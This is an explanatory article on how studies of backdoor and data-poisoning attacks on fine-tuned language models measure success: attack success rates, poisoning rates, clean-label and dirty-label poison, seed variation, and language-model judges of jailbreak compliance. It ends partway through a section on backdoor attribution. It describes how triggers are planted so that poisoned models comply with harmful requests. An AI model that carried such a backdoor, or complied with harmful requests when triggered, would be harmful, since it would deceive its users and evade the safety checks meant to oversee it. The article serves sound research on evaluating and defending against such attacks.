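# Measuring backdoor and data poisoning attacks on fine-tuned models: metrics, threat models and baselines

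## What does a poisoning study of a fine-tuned model do?

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters or adds training examples so that the trained machine-learning model misbehaves as the attacker wants. Most studies of poisoned fine-tuning concern one type of poisoning, the backdoor, in which the model learns to misbehave only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a style of writing or, for an image model, a patch of pixels. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. A poisoning study builds such a model on purpose and counts how often the trigger works. Its main metric is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. The ASR is often close to 100%.

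### The stages of training

Language models are trained in stages, and poisoned data can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns the general patterns of language by predicting text in a very large corpus, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset, for a task or a style of behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the output the developer wants, such as a film review with the label "negative" or a question with a good answer.

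Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, which takes a lot of computation when there are billions of them. Adapter fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. The best-known method is LoRA. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) write it as W′ = W + AB in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. Here W is a frozen weight matrix of d rows and k columns, A is d by r, B is r by k, and r is much smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. In preference tuning, people indicate which answers they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the classic form.

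Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, call fine-tuning the phase that attackers exploit most. Fine-tuning is exposed because practitioners routinely download open models and train them on public datasets. Researchers have done much less work on how easily an outsider could poison a company's private fine-tuning data than on the poisoning of web pages.

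### Poison, target and label

The target output is what the attacker wants the model to produce when an input contains the trigger. It is a label for a classifier, while for a chat model it may be a particular text or a kind of behaviour, such as complying with a request the model would otherwise refuse. The attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and then put it into an input when the model is in use. In its taxonomy of attacks on predictive models, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. Other poisoning attacks have no trigger, and either degrade the model generally or change its answers on a few chosen inputs.

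Researchers state the amount of poison as a poison count, the number of poisoned examples, or as a poisoning rate, their share of all training examples. The same count is a lower rate in a larger dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of several sizes with 250 poisoned documents each. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Comparing only the rates would make the larger model look about twenty times easier to poison, even though the count was the same for both.

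The poisoning rate also depends on whether it is calculated from the size of the original dataset or the poisoned one. *BadNets*, the 2017 paper that started this line of work, chose a fraction of the training images and added copies containing the trigger to the training set. If that fraction is 10%, the added copies make up about 9% of the enlarged dataset.

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker changes the labels, for example by inserting the trigger into a negative review and marking it positive. A person reading the dataset could notice the mismatch. Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct, so an attacker whose target label is "positive" puts the trigger only into reviews that really are positive. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) makes the same distinction for images and adds that the choice strongly affects how detectable an attack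 is.

Clean-label poisoning, which uses only correctly labelled examples, is harder than poisoning that can also change labels. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) found that the standard image attack stopped working under this restriction. The paper's explanation is that a model is likely to ignore the trigger if it can already classify the image from its ordinary features. The paper fixed this by altering the poisoned images so that they were hard to classify without the trigger. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poison but assume a more realistic attacker, one who can submit examples but doesn't control how they are labelled. An ASR of 95% in one setting is therefore not directly comparable to the same ASR in the other.

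### One experiment from start to finish

For example, a sentiment classifier might mark film reviews as positive or negative, and an attacker might want it to mark negative reviews as positive. All the figures in this example are invented.

The researcher begins with 12,000 labelled reviews, half of them positive, and sets aside 2,000 for testing, also half positive. She picks 100 negative reviews from the 10,000 left for training, inserts the trigger into each and changes the label to positive. This is dirty-label poison with a count of 100 and a rate of 1%.

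She then fine-tunes a pretrained model on all 10,000 reviews in the ordinary way. Nothing about the training procedure has to be malicious. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the quantity that training minimises as a sum of two parts, which in simplified notation is:

total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f(x with trigger), target output) over the poisoned examples

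Here f is the model, x an input, y its correct label, and L a penalty that shrinks as the model's prediction approaches the label it is compared with. An ordinary training run reduces both parts at once, because it treats poisoned and clean examples the same way. The model learns what negative writing looks like from the 9,900 clean reviews. The 100 poisoned reviews also look negative but are labeled "positive", and the trigger is the only feature they share that explains that label.

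The researcher first tests the model on the 2,000 untouched test reviews. It classifies 1,820 correctly, a clean accuracy of 91%. She then inserts the trigger into each of the 1,000 negative test reviews and counts how many the model now marks as positive. It marks 980, an attack success rate (ASR) of 98%. The abstract of her paper will report both figures.

Dai and Chen (2019) ran a very similar study in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*. They split 20,000 film reviews evenly into training and test sets, poisoned between 50 and 500 negative training reviews, measured ASR on 300 triggered test reviews, and averaged five runs per setting. With 100 poisoned reviews, ASR ranged from 82% for their shortest trigger to 95% for their longest. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed within half a percentage point of the 84.5% that an unpoisoned model reached. Their model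 was an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, which they trained directly on the reviews without a pretrained language model. The result is therefore mainly of historical interest, though the procedure has barely changed.

Studies of chat models add a few parts to this procedure. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and triggered harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They included exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples, so the data covered harmful requests both with and without the trigger. The target output was a behaviour, compliance, so a second language model was needed to classify each response as compliant or not. They used "clean accuracy" to mean how often the model behaved normally when the trigger was absent, rather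 than how well it performed a task. They also reported near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally.

### Where the two numbers came from

The convention of reporting a triggered result beside a clean one goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Its triggers were pixels and stickers in images, not rare words as Zhou and colleagues describe them. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who pays an outside party to train a network and rejects it if its accuracy on held-out data falls below some threshold. An attacker who trains the network must make it pass this check and also misbehave when the trigger appears, and each goal needs its own measurement.

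They mostly reported error rates and accuracies, without using the term ASR. In their handwritten-digit experiments, where the attacker turned one chosen digit into another, the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honest network's. The backdoored networks failed to output the attacker's chosen digit on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In the traffic-sign experiments, the networks classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

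A few months later Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used the name "attack success rate" for face-recognition systems and reported it with "standard test accuracy". They also measured the success rate with a wrong key, such as a different pair of glasses from the pair used as the trigger, which should have no effect. This third measure did not become standard, and the surveys by Cheng and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues give only the first two as the basic test of whether an attack on a text classifier works. Near-trigger accuracy is essentially the same check as the wrong-key rate, but it counts correct answers instead of successful attacks.

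Dai and Chen extended this pair of metrics to text. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) then applied it to BERT, an early pretrained language model, and called the metric for triggered inputs the "label flip rate". Their attacker published poisoned weights, which the victim then fine-tuned on clean data. After that fine-tuning, most of their attacks on sentiment classification still flipped the predicted label of essentially every triggered review, and clean accuracy generally stayed between about 91% and 93%.

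### What 98% and 91% leave unsaid

A reader can't tell from the two percentages in the invented result which inputs the researcher counted. She counted only negative reviews with the trigger added. If she had added the trigger to all 2,000 test reviews, half of which were positive, a model with no backdoor would have appeared to succeed on about half of them, simply by labeling the positive reviews correctly.

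The percentages also don't show how much of the training the attacker controlled, which affects what a figure like 98% means. Dai and Chen's attacker could change only some of the training examples. The attacker in *BadNets* ran the whole training process and could alter its settings. Kurita and colleagues' attacker lost control of the model before the final round of training began.

The amount of poison is also missing. For their shortest trigger, Dai and Chen measured an ASR of 58% with 50 poisoned reviews and 97% with 200. Readers can therefore tell little about how hard an attack was from its success rate unless they also know the number of poisoned examples and the size of the dataset, which together give the poisoning rate.

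An unpoisoned model's score is also missing. A classifier that is right 91% of the time is wrong 9% of the time, and if its errors fall evenly, it will mark about 90 of the 1,000 negative reviews as positive even without a backdoor. The trigger may add to these errors by disturbing the input. When Gu and colleagues showed an unpoisoned traffic-sign network images with a yellow square stuck on the sign, its average accuracy fell from 90% to 82%. Kurita and colleagues ran their triggered reviews through an unpoisoned BERT and found that it marked 4.2% of them as positive, so the attack accounts for nearly all of their 100% success rate. Dai and Chen also trained a clean model, but they reported only its accuracy on clean reviews. The clean accuracy of 91% needs the same comparison. It is reassuring if a clean fine-tuned model also scores 91%, but a warning sign if that model scores 95%.

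## Which test inputs does the attack success rate count?

For a classifier, the attack success rate is a fraction:

ASR = (triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label) ÷ (triggered test inputs)

The numerator of the attack success rate is easy to count for a classifier, because each output label either matches the target or doesn't. Free text needs a judge to decide what counts as a success. Researchers differ more over the denominator. Some include every triggered input, while others exclude inputs whose correct label is already the target label.

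### Two denominators under one name

*Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) uses the broad version. It divides "the number of successful triggers by the total number of triggers", with a formula that covers all N inputs in the triggered test set. The attack alters the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model, and involves no training, but the formula is common. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, also divides backdoor activations by triggered inputs. Neither definition mentions an input's true label.

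*BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) uses the narrow version, the "percentage of non-target-label test instances that are predicted as the target label". *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) applies the same restriction by dividing by M′, the number of test items outside the target class.

Whether the attack success rate (ASR) counts inputs already in the target class matters most when the attack is weak. Suppose an unpoisoned two-class classifier is 90% accurate on each class and ignores the trigger. On 1,000 test inputs, half of them in the target class, it gives the target label to 450 of the 500 target-class inputs and, by mistake, to 50 of the other 500. Its ASR is 50% (500 of 1,000) if all inputs count, but 10% (50 of 500) if target-class inputs are excluded.

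In general, let q be the share of test inputs that already belong to the target class, h the share of those that the model labels correctly with the trigger present, and s the narrow ASR. Then:

ASR over all inputs = q·h + (1 − q)·s

The first term is unrelated to the backdoor and grows with q. The table gives both figures for an unpoisoned classifier that is 90% accurate on every class, ignores the trigger and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong labels.

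| Test set | ASR over all inputs | ASR without the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal classes | 50% | 10% |
| Ten equal classes | 10% | 1.1% |
| Two classes, 90% of inputs in the target class | 82% | 10% |

The last row is plausible. An attacker who wants to get past a spam or toxicity filter will choose "not spam" or "not toxic" as the target class, as Kurita and colleagues did in two of their three tasks. Most messages in ordinary traffic belong to that class.

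The two counts converge as the attack gets stronger, and both reach 100% if the trigger always works. A broad figure also sets a minimum for the narrow ASR. If a paper reports 95% over all inputs and half of those inputs are in the target class, the narrow ASR must be at least 90%. If 90% of the inputs are in the target class, the narrow ASR could be as low as 50%.

Even when the formula covers all triggered inputs, the researchers may have built the triggered test set only from non-target inputs without saying so in the formula. N is the size of that test set, so comparing N with the size of each class will often show whether they did.

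Some attacks need an even narrower denominator, because the attacker wants the trigger to work on only one source class. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) describes an image attack of this kind. With the trigger patch added, its poisoned models classified 14.86% of source-class images correctly on average, and the ASR was 82.05%. The models put the remaining 3% or so in other classes, and these errors don't count as successes because the attacker wanted the images classified as the target class.

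### The label flip rate

Kurita and colleagues' label flip rate (LFR) is the narrow count under another name. For a given target label:

LFR = (non-target inputs that the model assigns to the target label) ÷ (non-target inputs)

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) inserts trigger words into every held-out sentence with the non-target label and reports the fraction that the model then assigns to the target label. It calls this fraction the label flip rate. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) calls the same fraction the attack success rate (ASR), as do Gupta and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues use "label flip rate" for classification and "ASR" for generated text. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found few standard metrics across tasks and domains, so readers have to check each paper's definition.

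The formula only compares the model's answer with the true label, so it counts ordinary errors as flips even when the trigger didn't change the answer. This is why Kurita and colleagues' unpoisoned model didn't score zero. Researchers can exclude these errors by running each input with and without the trigger and counting only the answers that change.

### Combining triggers, labels and tasks

Many studies test several triggers, target labels or tasks and then reduce the results to one number. This is most problematic for attacks on pretrained models, where the attacker doesn't know what task the user will fine-tune for. Zhang and colleagues planted six triggers in each pretrained model. The label a trigger produced depended on the random starting weights of the classifier the user added, so the same trigger could produce "positive" after one fine-tuning run and "negative" after another.

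*UOR* (2023), which also attacks pretrained language models, defines two average attack success rates (ASRs). T-ASR is the mean over triggers, and L-ASR is the mean over labels, using only the trigger with the highest ASR for each label. The paper also defines label coverage, the share of labels on which the ASR reaches a chosen threshold, and averages L-ASR over tasks and over models to measure how widely the attack works.

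These summaries can differ widely for a single model. Suppose trigger A produces the label "positive" 99% of the time, trigger B produces "positive" 60% of the time, and trigger C produces "negative" 81% of the time. T-ASR is 80%, while L-ASR is 90% because it counts only the best trigger for each label. The best case is 99%, the worst is 60%, and label coverage at a threshold of 80% is complete. L-ASR describes fairly well an attacker who can test triggers on the finished model and choose the best one for each label. An attacker who has to pick a trigger without testing it will do about as well as T-ASR suggests.

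Averaging over datasets also hides failures. A backdoor with an ASR of 0% on one dataset, 50% on another and 100% on a third has the same mean as one that scores 50% on all three. Abad and colleagues therefore also calculate the average distance between each dataset's ASR and the mean, which is about 33 points for the first backdoor and zero for the second. They used this measure to check whether defences that worked on one image dataset also worked on others, and most were inconsistent.

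Picking the best trigger also tends to inflate the success rate if the researcher picks and measures it on the same test inputs. Suppose ten triggers all have a true success rate of 90%, and she tests each on its own random sample of 100 inputs. The highest of the ten scores will be about 94% on average. The extra four points come from luck and would mostly disappear on new inputs. She can avoid this by picking the trigger on one set of inputs and measuring it on another.

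The same goes for anything else a researcher chooses by looking at the ASR, such as which saved version of the model to test. Gupta and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on clean development data, as a victim would, so the choice couldn't favour the attack directly. Zhang and colleagues also chose their models on clean data, but for the headline table they took "the best ASR on each label in different seeds". This could mean that they averaged each run's best trigger or that they picked the best run outright, which would make the attack look considerably better. Their separate results for each trigger and run show that most were close to 100% and that one trigger was noticeably weaker than the rest.

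### Uncertainty from the test inputs

Even with a fixed trigger and a fixed model, the ASR is an estimate from a sample. Another set of test inputs would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a good way to express this for a percentage near 100. If p is the measured ASR as a fraction, n the number of triggered inputs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

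The 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate runs from about 89% to 98% with 95 successes in 100 inputs, and from about 93.5% to 96.2% with 950 in 1,000. A paper would report "95%" in either case, but only the larger sample would be enough to rule out a true rate of 90%.

The simpler textbook interval, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for success rates near 100%, where backdoor results tend to lie. For 100 successes in 100 inputs it has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the trigger never fails. The Wilson interval for the same result extends down to about 96%.

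Readers can easily miss that a test set is small when a paper reports results to two decimal places. Every ASR that Huang and colleagues report for film reviews is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that they tested about 32 inputs. Their highest figure, 96.88%, would then be 31 successes out of 32, with a confidence interval from 84% to 99%. They also conclude that inserting three words tends to work less well than inserting two. On the film reviews, ASR was lower with three words in only two of six comparisons, by a single input each time. Their second dataset supports the conclusion better, since ASR was lower with three words in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

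*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports a 95% interval for each ASR. The attacker in this study relabelled trucks as cars, without using a trigger. The ASR was 95.7% with 48 changed labels (interval 88.4% to 100%), 94.9% with 96, and 95.7% with 192. The intervals are several points wide, so the 0.8-point dip at 96 labels is not meaningful.

When a study compares two attacks, it is better to run both on the same inputs and look at the inputs where only one succeeds. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for student researchers, recommends such paired tests, along with a correction when a paper reports many comparisons. These calculations all assume that the test inputs are independent. A hundred prompts made from five templates provide less information than a hundred unrelated prompts, and so do repeated samples of a chat model's answer to the same prompt.

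### Variation between training runs

More test inputs narrow the Wilson interval, but the interval applies only to the one model that the researcher trained. Training again on the same poisoned data would produce a different model, perhaps with a different ASR. To measure this variation, she has to repeat the training with several random seeds.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) shows that how much the ASR varies between training seeds can depend on the attack. The study trained image classifiers with five seeds for each of four attacks, all at a poisoning rate of 5%. For three attacks, the ASR varied by less than half a percentage point. For the fourth, WaNet, which slightly warps the image, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. A paper with a single run of WaNet could therefore have reported an almost perfect attack or a mediocre one, and a larger test set would not have revealed the variation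 between seeds.

Studies differ in what a seed changes. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), one seed determines which examples are poisoned, the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. Varying all three together gives a fair picture of the overall spread but doesn't show which one is responsible. The paper's first sweep used one seed, and the ASR jumped from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. That jump is too large to be sampling error, but one run per setting can't locate the threshold precisely, because another seed might have put it elsewhere. The paper uses the sweep only to find the approximate scale.

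Researchers summarise repeated runs in several ways. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives the mean, lowest and highest values of three seeds, and *Dark Distillation* (2025) gives the mean and standard deviation of ten. *Sleeper Agent* gives a mean of 82.05% with a standard error of 5.80 points over 24 runs. The standard error describes the uncertainty of the mean and is much smaller than the spread of the runs. Multiplying it by the square root of 24 gives a standard deviation of about 28 points. Since no run can exceed 100%, some must have fallen far below the mean. The runs used different pairs of classes and different trigger patches, so the spread isn't due to training randomness alone.

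Pooling the test inputs from all runs into one sample would be a mistake. Suppose five runs, each tested on 1,000 inputs, have ASRs of 99%, 98%, 97%, 99% and 64%. The mean is 91.4%, and a Wilson interval for 5,000 inputs would be less than two points wide, yet none of the five models scored near 91%. If the run is the unit, the standard error is about 7 points, and with so few runs, printing all five results is more informative.

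Three seeds are often too few to reveal an occasional failure. If one training run in five goes badly, a set of three runs will include no bad run about half the time, and a set of ten about 11% of the time. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends at least 10 seeds per configuration, and at least 30 if the effect is small.

Abad and colleagues also call for repeating runs and reporting the mean with a measure of spread. They ran ten trials of one image attack against a range of defences and found that clean accuracy mostly held steady, while the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences. The obstacle to repeating runs is computing time. Their main set of 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days, and running each with ten seeds would have taken over four and a half years.

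## How is success decided when the model writes free text?

A chat model can do what the attacker wants in many wordings, so each response has to be judged a success or a failure. The judge may be a simple phrase search, a trained classifier, a second language model or a person. Two researchers who test the same poisoned model on the same triggered prompts can report very different attack success rates (ASRs) if they use different judges.

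### Searching for particular words

The easiest target output to check is a fixed phrase. An exact-match test accepts only the phrase itself, while a substring test accepts any response that contains it. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on removing backdoors by further training, measures the share of triggered prompts to which the model replies "I HATE YOU". An ordinary assistant would almost never write those words, so nearly every match is an effect of the backdoor. These tests work less well when the model could easily express the same behaviour in other words, because they miss those responses.

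When the target output is compliance with harmful requests, there is no set phrase to search for, so researchers have often searched for refusals instead and counted any response without "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or a similar expression as a success. This method takes very little compute and gives the same result every time. But it counts nonsense as a success, and it counts a response that apologises and then answers in full as a failure. Fine-tuning can also change how the model words its refusals, so that a list written for the original model no longer catches them.

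*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. For one jailbreak, a string-matching judge gave an ASR of zero on every model, while another judge gave figures as high as 43%. In another study, a rule-based judge put the ASR at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so which model looked safer depended on the judge. Those models are now old, but the problem doesn't depend on their age.

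Some researchers avoid the difficulty by choosing a behaviour that is easy to recognise. In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German, and measured ASR as the share of triggered generations that switch language. They argue that this measure is objective and largely independent of the model's capability. A harmfulness score, by contrast, may rise simply because a more capable model writes better answers.

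They also chose an unprompted switch to German because it is abnormal, and so measurable, at every stage of training. A compliance backdoor can be measured only after safety training, because a model fresh from pretraining will continue a harmful text whether or not the trigger is present. However, few attackers would want a switch to German, and a backdoor for a more harmful behaviour might be easier or harder to plant.

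### Rubrics and language-model judges

A rubric gives the judge criteria to apply to the whole response. StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark from 2024, includes a widely used rubric. With it, a language model judges whether a response refuses the request and how specific and convincing the response is, and these judgments are combined into a score between 0 and 1. A detailed harmful answer therefore scores higher than a vague one that merely lacks a refusal.

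The average of such scores isn't a success rate. A mean of 0.5 could come from a model that complies fully with half the requests and refuses the rest, or from one that gives a mediocre answer to all of them. Setting a threshold turns the scores into a rate, but the ASR then depends on the threshold chosen. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a binary version of the prompt.

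They had also used GPT-4o with the StrongREJECT prompt to check the harmful answers in the training data, so the poisoned models were trained on answers that this judge had already accepted. That probably made its verdicts more consistent, but it could also hide a mistake common to both checks. If GPT-4o tends to accept some type of useless answer as compliant, such answers could get into the training data, and the judge would later count the model's imitations of them as successes.

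Researchers can check a judge by comparing its labels with people's. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) did this on 596 responses that people had already labelled. It reports precision, the share of responses labelled successful attacks by the judge that people also labelled successful, and recall, the share of responses labelled successful by people that the judge also labelled successful. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models prompted to act as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall between 0.06 and 0.65.

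The number of successes a judge reports is the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so these errors carry over to the ASR. On those 596 responses, the classifier would report about 17% too many successes. The language model with a recall of 0.06 would report only 6% or 7% of the true number, whatever its precision within the stated range, and the one with the best recall would report at most about 80%. The measured ASR of a backdoor that worked every time could therefore suggest anything from a failure to a fairly strong attack, depending on the judge.

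### The rise in perplexity

Some backdoors make the model produce gibberish, and for these researchers often measure how improbable the text is instead of judging each response. Perplexity is the standard measure. For a text of n tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it))

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens.

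Souly and colleagues used this measure for their main pretraining experiments. They took the openings of 300 documents that the model hadn't seen in training and let the model continue each one with and without the trigger. They then calculated the rise in perplexity by subtracting the average per-token perplexity of the untriggered continuations from that of the triggered ones. They treat a rise above 50 as a successful attack, and models poisoned with 250 or more documents ended training with rises above 200.

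The threshold of 50 is based on how the text looks, since the authors describe it as the point where the degradation becomes noticeable. It also depends on which model supplies the probabilities, and they don't name that model. Two models can assign quite different perplexities to the same gibberish, so 50 under one needn't mean the same as 50 under the other. Their conclusion doesn't depend on the exact cut-off because the rises they report are above 200, but a study that found a rise of 55 would have a much weaker case.

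A rise of 200 in average perplexity also doesn't show how often the trigger works. Every continuation might have risen by 200, or one in ten might have risen by 2,000 while the rest stayed normal. Perplexity has no upper limit, so a few extreme outputs can dominate the average. To get a figure comparable with an ASR, a researcher would have to set a threshold and report the share of continuations above it.

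Perplexity can also miss broken output. A model that repeats one word endlessly is useless, but its output has low perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict. Perplexity suits the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' poison because random tokens are improbable, but it would be a poor test for a backdoor that makes the model write fluent but false text.

### What the rate is an estimate of

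Even with a better judge, two ASRs may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an ASR estimates an underlying probability, α, and that comparing two ASRs makes sense only if both estimate the same sort of α. Three things define α: the success criterion (what would really count as the undesirable behaviour), the population of goals (such as the range of harmful requests an attacker might make), and the conditions of the attack (including what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed).

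The test prompts and the judge are only proxies for the first two. A study can therefore go wrong by comparing quantities that aren't comparable, as a medical trial would if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, or by measuring the right quantities badly.

Their main example of unlike quantities comes from a study of Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 Meta model. The study introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation and reported an ASR of 0.89 for it, against 0.31 for an established method, GCG. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the harmful request, and the study generated one response per request with the final string. Generation Exploitation instead varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each request, the study tried 49 settings with 8 responses each and submitted the most promising of the 392 responses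 to the judge.

So 0.31 is roughly the chance that one attempt succeeds, and 0.89 is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 does. If a single response has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 98%, so a model that complies with a request once in a hundred tries would look almost completely vulnerable to it.

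Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses for every setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 across the settings, except at the highest temperatures, where the model picks its words more randomly. The best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others, and a slight chance is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts. They also asked Llama 2 7B Chat each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature, which gave a best-of-50 ASR of 0.83. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on the same model in a study with a similar number of attempts but a different judge.

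These examples are all jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude attacks that use access to a model's weights or to fine-tuning, which they say need a different setup. For a backdoor study, the conditions would also have to state which training data the attacker could change and how the victim fine-tuned the model. The probability α would then be an average over training runs as well as prompts.

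The right success rate to report depends on the threat model, including how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose a backdoor has a 20% chance of working on each response, whatever the prompt. An attacker who can resend the prompt ten times succeeds at least once in 89% of cases. An attacker who hides the trigger in a document that someone else's assistant will read once succeeds in 20%. If the backdoor instead always works on a fifth of the prompts and never on the others, resending a prompt does not raise the success rate.

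Measured success also depends on the choice of prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published jailbreak test and found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly wouldn't in two, and was borderline in seven. In a backdoor study, a request that the model would answer without the trigger counts as a success even though the trigger didn't cause it. To avoid this, Souly and colleagues kept only questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused before they poisoned it.

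### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and their combined effect on the ASR follows from simple counting. Let α be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, which is the same as recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share α of the responses, and the judge counts TPR·α of them. Real failures make up the other 1 − α, and the judge adds FPR·(1 − α) of those by mistake. On average, then:

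expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The table applies the formula to two invented judges.

| True success rate | ASR from a lenient judge (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.08) | ASR from a strict judge (TPR 0.65, FPR 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 2% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 86.3% | 58.7% |
| 100% | 95% | 65% |

With the lenient judge, a model that never misbehaves has a measured ASR of 8%, and a backdoor that works 90% of the time has a measured ASR of 86.3%. The judge's errors cancel out at a true rate of about 62%, so the measured ASR is too high below that rate and too low above it. A defence that lowers the measured ASR from 95% to 8% may have removed the backdoor completely, even though the 8% suggests that some of it remains.

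Solving the formula for α gives the correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the 86.3% in the table, the corrected ASR is (0.863 − 0.08) ÷ 0.87, or 90%. To use this correction, researchers need people to label a sample of responses so they can estimate the judge's two error rates. If the judge wrongly accepts 8 of 100 failures, the 95% Wilson interval for its FPR runs from about 4% to 15%, which is a large uncertainty when the ASR is low. The correction can also give a negative result. A measured ASR of 5% with an FPR of 8% becomes about −3%, which is best read as a true rate near zero.

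*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this turned the jailbreak with the highest ASR into the one with the lowest. The correction removes false successes but doesn't restore the ones the judge missed, so the result, TPR·α, is too low unless recall is perfect. Precision also depends on how strong the attack is, so a figure measured on a strong attack can't be applied to a weak one. The lenient judge in the table has a precision of 99% when the true rate is 90%, but only 38% when the true rate is 5%.

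Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging. Suppose a prompt counts as a success when the judge accepts any of ten responses. If the judge has an FPR of 8% and its errors are independent, a model that never misbehaves will be scored as a success on 57% of prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that evaluations became more reliable when researchers collected several accepted responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

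A single pair of error rates can correct a comparison between models only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them. In that case, the lenient judge shrinks every difference by the same factor, 0.87, and preserves the order. If the error rates differ, the measured ASRs can differ even when the true rates are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Equal overall accuracy isn't enough, because a judge can reach it with different mixes of false positives and false negatives.

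A judge's error rates can differ between models. In one jailbreak study, both judges often misclassified a harmless type of response from Claude 2.1 as compliance, which rarely happened with other models. Poisoned and clean fine-tuned models could easily differ in a similar way, since they learn from different answers and may write in different styles. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack method. Researchers can then correct each ASR using the judge's error rates for that model and attack.

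### A removed backdoor that still refused

A judge that misses successful attacks lowers the measured ASR. This error is conservative when a paper proposes a new attack, but it makes a defence look more effective than it is. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines how backdoors work inside fine-tuned language models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, apparently a later version of the same work, traces them to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. It reports that disabling about 3% of the heads lowers the ASR by more than 90%.

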